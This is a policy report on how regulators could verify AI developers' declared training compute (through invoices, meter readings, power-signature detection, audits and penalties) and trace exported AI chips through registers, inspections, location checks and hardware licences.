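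In their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose that officials compare a developer's two estimates of training compute, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's design. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. The Commission can already ask for the inputs, because the AI Act requires developers to document their training time and energy use. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest accepting cluster-wide averages instead of a log for each chip.

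Officials cannot detect fraud by comparing two figures from the same developer, because a developer that invents one can invent the other to match. They need at least one figure from somebody else.

Suppose Larkfield wants to keep its run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP below the American threshold. It declares that it used 50,000 H100s for 41 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, which gives 7.1 × 10²⁵. It also declares a model of 1 trillion parameters trained on 11.8 trillion tokens, and the design formula gives 7.1 × 10²⁵ again. The two figures agree because the same people wrote both. Officials then ask the cloud company for its invoices and the electricity supplier for its meter readings:

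| Source | Chip-hours | Training compute at 40 per cent of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's declaration | 49 million | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Cloud company's invoices | 120 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Meter reading of 168 million kWh, at 1.4 kWh per chip-hour | 120 million | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

The invoices and the meter readings come from different companies, and both imply about 2.4 times the figure Larkfield declared. Poor chip performance could explain the gap only if the chips had averaged 16 per cent of peak speed over the 120 million chip-hours, which is below the usual range for language-model training.

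A better excuse is that Larkfield spent the other 71 million chip-hours on experiments and on answering customers, neither of which counts. To check this, officials would need to see what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The data centre keeps a record of its chips' work, a verifier checks the record, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At 40 per cent of peak speed, Larkfield would need only about 20 million more chip-hours to reach 10²⁶, so it would have to account for at least 51 million of the 71 million. The verifier could rerun a sample of the recorded jobs, though only in a data centre that Larkfield trusted with its code.

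A tenfold threshold would not have flagged this case. That margin may suit a comparison between two rough estimates, but a more than twofold difference between a declaration and an invoice should be enough for officials to ask questions.

Power readings may eventually show what kind of computing a data centre is doing, as well as how much. The chips in a large training run repeat the same cycle in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a method that looks for this pattern. In tests on simulated data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in a facility that had declared only inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective of eight ways of hiding a run, it still detected at least 87 per cent of runs over a full day. The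 method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a different approach, comparing the current a chip draws with recordings of the jobs its operator has declared. This worked when the recordings covered every declared job, but the alarm was also on 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm shows that a job is undeclared, but an inspector still has to find out whether it is training. Frontier runs also use many thousands of chips, which is a much harder setting than the one tested.

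### Hearing about a run nobody declared

Cloud companies are the most promising source of evidence for checking developers' declarations, because they know who has rented tens of thousands of connected chips and for how long. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring them to identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, as banks must identify customers under anti-money-laundering rules. Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked, called for a narrower version covering foreign customers of American cloud companies.

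Billing records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, and they don't cover Google or Meta, which train on their own chips. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives the Commission authority over cloud companies' data. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures they declare. That would help an honest developer prove its figures are accurate but would not expose one that had declared nothing.

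Chip purchases show who could train a large model. Meta, for example, announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, enough for about ten simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. Officials could map large clusters from such announcements and from reports by chip sellers. The map would not show what anyone did with the chips, and several of the largest owners, such as Microsoft and Amazon, rent chips to other companies.

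Electricity data also cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Larkfield's 50,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts, which an electricity supplier would notice, but a data centre serving customers can draw as much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds other possible checks, including satellite and infrared images, news reports, social media posts about construction, and inspections for hidden rooms. It also suggests looking for implausible explanations, such as an AI company claiming to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Erben and colleagues regard unilateral monitoring as intrusive and would keep it for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

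Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, so an official could question a developer whose model does far better than its declared compute would suggest. The method costs little and requires no confidential information, but Epoch AI's average error is a factor of 2.2. If the estimate were 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an error of that size could put the true figure at 9 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold, or at 4.4 × 10²⁶. A developer with better methods would also appear to have underreported its compute, and one that kept its model for internal use would have no public scores.

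#### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that meters cannot detect, such as an intention to hide a training run. Erben and colleagues recommend protected reporting channels for staff of developers and cloud companies. The EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act.

Illinois's protection extends only to a "covered employee", which the Illinois General Assembly defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher at Larkfield would qualify, but an accountant who noticed 71 million unexplained chip-hours probably would not, and neither would anyone at the cloud company. They would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section at all. Drafters who want reports of undeclared runs should protect the people who handle the invoices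 and run the data centres.

Whistleblowing is limited because nobody has to come forward. Still, a frontier training run involves many people at several companies, and it is hard to keep all of them quiet for 100 days.

### Counting linked sites together

A training run can be spread over several sites, so a rule that looks at each building separately may miss it. The 2023 federal executive order had this problem in its reporting rule for computing clusters, which covered only machines in a single data centre with a combined peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have had a combined peak of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but neither would have been reportable as a cluster. The order's separate duty to report training runs would have covered a run spread across both sites.

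New York and Illinois avoid the problem by counting the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. Both laws define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If Larkfield and a partner each supplied 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same model, the state could treat them as one developer with a run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission similarly adds up the compute of models that are trained separately and then merged.

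These rules settle what the developer must do, but officials still have to find each part of a split training run. Suppose Larkfield rents 25,000 chips from each of two cloud companies. Each company would see about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of use, so neither would file a report if the law required cloud companies to report only runs above 10²⁶. The reporting threshold for cloud companies therefore has to be well below the threshold for developers, and one office has to add up the reports for each customer, including its subsidiaries. The November export rule already counts linked data centres together, but only when they are run by the same operator, so it would not combine two unrelated cloud companies.

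### Who does the checking

The state laws mostly leave developers to decide whether they are covered. The company conducting a training run knows the most about it, and this arrangement costs the state almost nothing. Self-assessment is reasonable for companies such as OpenAI, whose models are clearly over the threshold, but it is a weak check on a company close to the threshold.

EU officials are in the strongest position to check what developers declare. The Commission can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what officials may ask to see, including source code, parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model. An inspector could check one of the two numbers in the design formula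 by counting the parameters. The list does not mention the infrastructure used to train the model, so officials would probably have to request the logs as documents. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if the dialogues fail.

Illinois is the only American state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, though the developer can require the auditor to read the material on site and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

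The audit covers the safety plan, the reports published with new models and the summaries of internal risks, but not the compute figure. A company that understates its compute may also escape the audit, because the duty applies only to developers above the threshold. A newly covered developer has 90 days before the duty begins, so an auditor hired on the deadline would arrive with only ten days of Larkfield's run left.

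The legislature could fix much of this by requiring any company that rents or owns enough chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year to have an auditor confirm its total compute. The audit would require invoices and job records, take perhaps a week, and involve no judgment about safety. The work would be closer to financial auditing than to AI research, so many more firms could do it.

The rules on independence also differ. In Illinois the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. In the EU the Commission appoints the experts who carry out its evaluations, and it considers whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The EU approach is the better safeguard, though in a field this small it may rule out many of the most qualified people.

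### Do the penalties bite?

New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish its safety plan or report an incident. The maximum fine is less than 0.3 per cent of the $360 million cost of Larkfield's run, or under seven hours' rent on its chips. It is 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the cost of GPT-6 Astra, at $500 million to $1 billion. New York's legislators originally set the cap at $10 million, according to the earlier text at Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), and reduced it in the 2026 amendments.

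The cost of the run shows how small the fine is, but a company deciding whether to cheat would compare the fine with what it saves. Hiding a run makes financial sense when

saving from not declaring > chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose compliance would cost Larkfield $5 million a year. A single $1 million fine would not deter it from hiding its run, even if detection were certain. But if Larkfield hid its run, it would fail to publish its safety plan and model report and to send four quarterly summaries. The state could argue for a $1 million fine for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other five, or $16 million in all. Declaring would then be cheaper if Larkfield thought its chance of being caught was above 31 per cent. However, a court might not accept that violations discovered together count as "subsequent" ones, which carry the higher fine.

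The EU's maximum fine for Larkfield, $24 million, lowers the break-even chance to 21 per cent. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum rises to $1.5 billion while the state caps stay the same, so the state fines are weakest against the largest companies, whose models matter most.

Neither state's AI law specifically penalizes a false compute figure. The ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the safety plan, and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty of $1,000 a day for false information applies to the registration statement, which has no field for compute. If New York's AI office added one, a false entry would cost Larkfield $365,000 a year. The AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission fine a developer for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request.

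Penalties other than fines may matter more. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. If a quarter of Larkfield's $800 million revenue came from Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it up to $200 million. In the United States, knowingly making a false declaration to a federal register would be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Executives may be much less willing to risk prison than $1 million of the company's money.

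## Tracing chips after they are sold

An export licence controls where a chip may go when it is sold, but the buyer can move or resell it for years afterwards. So far, most public evidence about where such chips end up has come from criminal cases, which tend to begin long after the chips have been moved.

### What prosecutors have found

The largest American case involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company, the former head of its Taiwan office and a Taiwanese broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis report for Reuters that the three allegedly helped smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology. Converge Digest describes that sum as the total value of the servers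 purchased, and says prosecutors trace about $510 million of it to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November, the co-founder denies the charges and the former Taiwan head is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, over more than $300 million of hardware allegedly smuggled to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that the indictment relies on bank records and emails. One purchase order, for about $7.6 million, covered 27 H100 servers that went to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged conspirator later emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to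 China. Much of the money in the case moved in 2024, two years before the arrest.

In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The "central figure" among them is a senior Nvidia manager, the first of the company's employees known to face such charges, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors say 74 of the servers entered China. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 592 chips, with about the same combined TPP as the 2,000 H100s in Senja's order.

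The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) report 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. They also say fines in export-control cases of all kinds have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden years, but they give no dollar amounts.

Prosecutions reveal only detected smuggling. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s working together, they could do about 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, over four times the American threshold for training runs, while 10,000 could do less than a third of the threshold. The range is too wide to show whether smuggled chips alone could support a frontier model.

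### Megaspeed and the limits of BIS

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm that rented chips to Chinese customers, shows how slowly an investigation can move even when officials are suspicious early. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police. Nvidia stopped selling to the firm that month. Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and by 11 November 2026 nobody had reported any charges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

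The case became a scandal that month, when news organisations reported a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. He resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The departments could answer that a criminal case needs evidence that will stand up in court, but stopping new shipments needs much less, as Nvidia's own decision in June 2025 suggests.

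BIS also has little money for this work. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same route in four federal cases and notes that BIS's budget is a fraction of the money involved. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for 2025, for both licensing and enforcement. That is about a thirteenth of the sum in the Super Micro case alone.

A small agency needs tools that tell it where to look. Six are in use or under discussion:

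| Tool | Readiness in December 2026 | Main cost | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | In use | Staff time and delayed orders | Seller, buyer and the buyer's owners |
| Resale register | Possible with existing software | Filing and checking entries | Every holder of a chip |
| Inspection after shipment | In use | Officials' time and travel | Host government and data centre |
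| Disclosure in the host country | Possible under local law | Reporting by data centres | Host government |
| Location checks | Software in use, secure hardware unfinished | Small per chip, plus some lost sales | Chip designer and operator |
| Operating licences in hardware | Research stage | Redesigned chips and lost sales | Designers, factories and buyers |

### Customer checks and hidden owners

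A seller can easily miss a Chinese owner hidden behind subsidiaries. Suppose Senja, a Malaysian buyer, belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which belongs to another in Dubai, which belongs to a manufacturer in Shenzhen. The export rules cover Senja because its ultimate parent is in China, but the seller, Dunmore, can apply them only if it discovers all three links. The Malaysian company register would normally list only the first, and Senja has an incentive not to disclose the others. Senja's owner could also change a month after delivery.

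A drafter could require Senja to declare its ultimate owners to BIS as well as to Dunmore, and to report any change above 5 per cent, the threshold New York uses for private AI developers. A false declaration would then itself be an offence, and officials could compare what Senja told different sellers. Ansari considers customer checks by cloud companies a near-term tool and sees the same need for coordination, because a customer that one company refuses can split its business among several others.

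These checks also burden honest buyers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an American server seller with a base in Malaysia who says customers that had already passed screening now face a new layer of compliance. He worries about "vilifying an entire region". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) reports that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion, which makes it hard to judge whether the burden is worthwhile.

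### A register that follows each resale

Customer checks cover one sale at a time. A register could follow the chip itself, much as a car register does. Suppose the law requires holders to record each chip's serial number and location. When a chip changes hands, both seller and buyer must file within 30 days, and the seller remains responsible until the buyer does. Senja's 2,000 H100s arrive in 250 servers:

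| Date | Event | Who files | Senja holds | Others hold | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Dunmore delivers 2,000 chips | Dunmore and Senja | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 June | Senja sells 400 to a firm in Jakarta | Both firms | 1,600 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 September | Senja sells 240 to a firm in Singapore | Senja only | 1,360 | 400 | 240 |
| 2 October | Filing deadline passes | Nobody | 1,360 | 400 | 240 |

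On 3 October a BIS official would see that 240 chips, worth $7.2 million new, have no confirmed holder. The official would have their serial numbers and the names of the last confirmed holder and the supposed buyer. The Singapore firm may have forgotten the form, or it may never have heard of Senja. Either way, the official could ask within weeks of the sale, whereas the Los Angeles investigators worked from two-year-old invoices.

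A register is much worse at detecting false entries. If Senja sold the 240 chips, filed nothing and kept reporting 1,600, the totals would still balance, and somebody would have to visit the building to find that chips were missing.

The database would be cheap, since even 20 million chips is a small number of records for modern software. Getting reliable entries from thousands of companies, many of them outside American jurisdiction, would cost more. BIS could refuse new chips to any holder with unexplained gaps in its records, which would matter to a growing cloud company but not to one that never plans to buy again. Holders would object that the register reveals how much computing power each of them has. Officials could keep the register confidential and record only the city where each chip is held, but hacking would remain a risk, as it is for a detailed register of training runs.

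A register of exports alone would also miss a chip that a company buys in Texas and takes abroad without declaring it. The commerce-power draft described earlier, which registers domestic sales too, would cover that chip from its first sale.

### Visiting the data centre

Inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. With a register, they could check a sample instead of counting every chip. If Senja claims 200 servers and 30 are missing, an inspector who checks 20 serial numbers at random has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

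That figure assumes the inspector chooses the servers and Senja has no time to prepare. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for calling its inspections "periodic" and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The Super Micro case supports this argument. In August 2025 the company's own compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China.

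BIS could make Senja's consent to inspection a condition of its licence, but American officials would still need the Malaysian government's permission to inspect a site in Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia also checks customers' sites after shipment, and can press them for access because it controls their future supplies. But Nvidia has a conflict of interest, since reporting a missing server may lose it a customer, so its visits are better as a supplement to official inspections.

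### Help from the host country

A host government has legal powers that BIS lacks. Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, and it could also require data centres to disclose how many chips they hold and who owns and uses them. Its officials could then compare Senja's answers with customs and electricity records. The email in the Los Angeles case suggests this could be valuable, since a Malaysian official was apparently told, well before the American arrest, that the servers had left for China.

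Malaysia would pay for the reporting and might lose investment if data-centre companies moved to a neighbour that requires less disclosure, while the United States would get most of the security benefit. In return, the United States could, for example, drop the licence requirement for countries whose disclosure rules work. The five countries on the November list would then have a reason to compete to have the strictest checks.

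### Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends a question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

If one of Senja's chips responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, and a response from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow response is much less informative, because a congested network can delay a response from a chip that is where it should be.

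In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

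On 30 November Nvidia largely settled the question of basic feasibility when it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 chips, Martin reports. That is about half a per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres. The software judges a chip's location from data about the server and the delay in its signals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

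The software runs on the customer's own server, so it works best when the customer is willing to cooperate. Someone who sells 240 chips to a smuggler will not keep reporting on them, but Nvidia can still see which chips stopped reporting and ask why. Stronger assurance requires keeping the secret key safe inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart identify this as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

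Customers may also object to a foreign company, and perhaps its government, monitoring their equipment. A location check alone reveals only the general area, but Fleet Intelligence also sends Nvidia data on how the hardware is running, which strengthens the objection. Some buyers might choose Huawei instead. The server seller whom Martin interviewed said he would gladly accept the software if it helped his customers get approval, so faster licences for tracked chips might offset some of the lost sales.

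### Licences that expire inside the chip

A location check can reveal a diverted chip but cannot stop it from working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out. The second processor could block large computations that lack a current licence, or block the chip if it cannot confirm the chip's location. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

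Suppose each chip needs a new authorisation every three months, the interval Petrie and colleagues give as an example for software updates. If Senja's 240 missing chips left just after a renewal, they could perform about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP before they stopped working, less than 1 per cent of the American threshold. The smuggler's customers would presumably pay much less for chips that expire within three months.

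The added circuitry need not be large. Ansari describes a related design with 10,000 security blocks spread across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Time is a greater obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. On that estimate, if work began in January 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

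Buyers have good reason to worry about a device that can switch off their data centre. Officials could use it in an unrelated trade dispute, and a thief who stole the key that signs the authorisations could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as well as those held by smugglers. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia has emphasised that Fleet Intelligence contains no kill switch, backdoor or hardware tracking and cannot change how a chip behaves. Hardware licences would require Nvidia to build much of what it has told customers is absent.

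Petrie and colleagues answer that the design should be open for anyone to examine, and that the chip's owner or a group of states could control the rules instead of one government. This would reduce the risk of political misuse, but an owner who controls the rules could also let a chip run anywhere. Ansari argues that designers should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, which is the standard international nuclear inspectors use. This seems achievable sooner for chips. Inspectors would find a broken seal on their next visit, and nobody would need the power to shut down chips remotely.

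### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to keep all three in the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. As of 5 December, however, leaders had not released the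 final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

The committee's March text would let Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including regular audits at the buyer's site and signal-based location checks, rather than require a tracking device in every chip. An earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee would also have let American-headquartered companies certify that they still controlled their chips. Within a year of enactment, every covered chip sent abroad would need such a mechanism, and companies would have to tell BIS when one failed to confirm that a chip had not reached a prohibited recipient.

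Commerce would then have two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the president signs the bill this month, that requirement might not take effect until December 2030. Rehman notes that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first step, and thinks the new deadlines are much too slow. But a rule that took effect in June would probably require little more than Nvidia's current software, since secure hardware will take years to design.

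Her argument about the register is stronger. The March text allows Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user but does not require it to. PolicyRisk, summarising an earlier version, says Commerce could require licence holders to supply the information. A compulsory record would cost little more than an optional one, and inspectors need a list of the chips that should be in a building to identify any that are missing.

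### An international register

An American register would leave out chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers, so Scher and Thiergart consider how governments could keep a shared account. Each country would declare its chips, and inspectors would check the declarations or watch the factories. Cameras or location checks would then confirm that the chips had not moved. The scheme would track chips more than data centres, because few factories make the chips, whereas a hidden building is hard to find and developers can increasingly train one model across many small sites.

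Ansari describes proposals that go further. One combines chip registers with hardware-enforced compute limits. Another, from Belfield, would have states sign a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari observes that these proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet work well enough for governments to rely on.

All of these proposals assume extensive cooperation. The United States, Taiwan and China would have to report what their factories produce, and host countries would have to admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart openly assume strong political will. They add that the task is easier if few countries hold many chips, which is partly an effect of export controls. This is unlikely to reassure China, which would be joining a register that works best when American controls have kept chips away from Chinese companies.

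The register would also have to be unusually accurate. If it covered 20 million chips and 1 per cent were missing, the gap would be 200,000 chips. If those were H100s, a state that had secretly gathered them could conduct six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Ordinary losses, breakages and clerical errors could easily add up to 1 per cent, so inspectors could not treat a gap of that size as proof of cheating. They would have to look for gaps concentrated in one country or one seller's batches, which requires records of individual chips and resales. The United States and its allies could start collecting those records in a shared register without China. The register would at least show which of their own buyers had lost chips.
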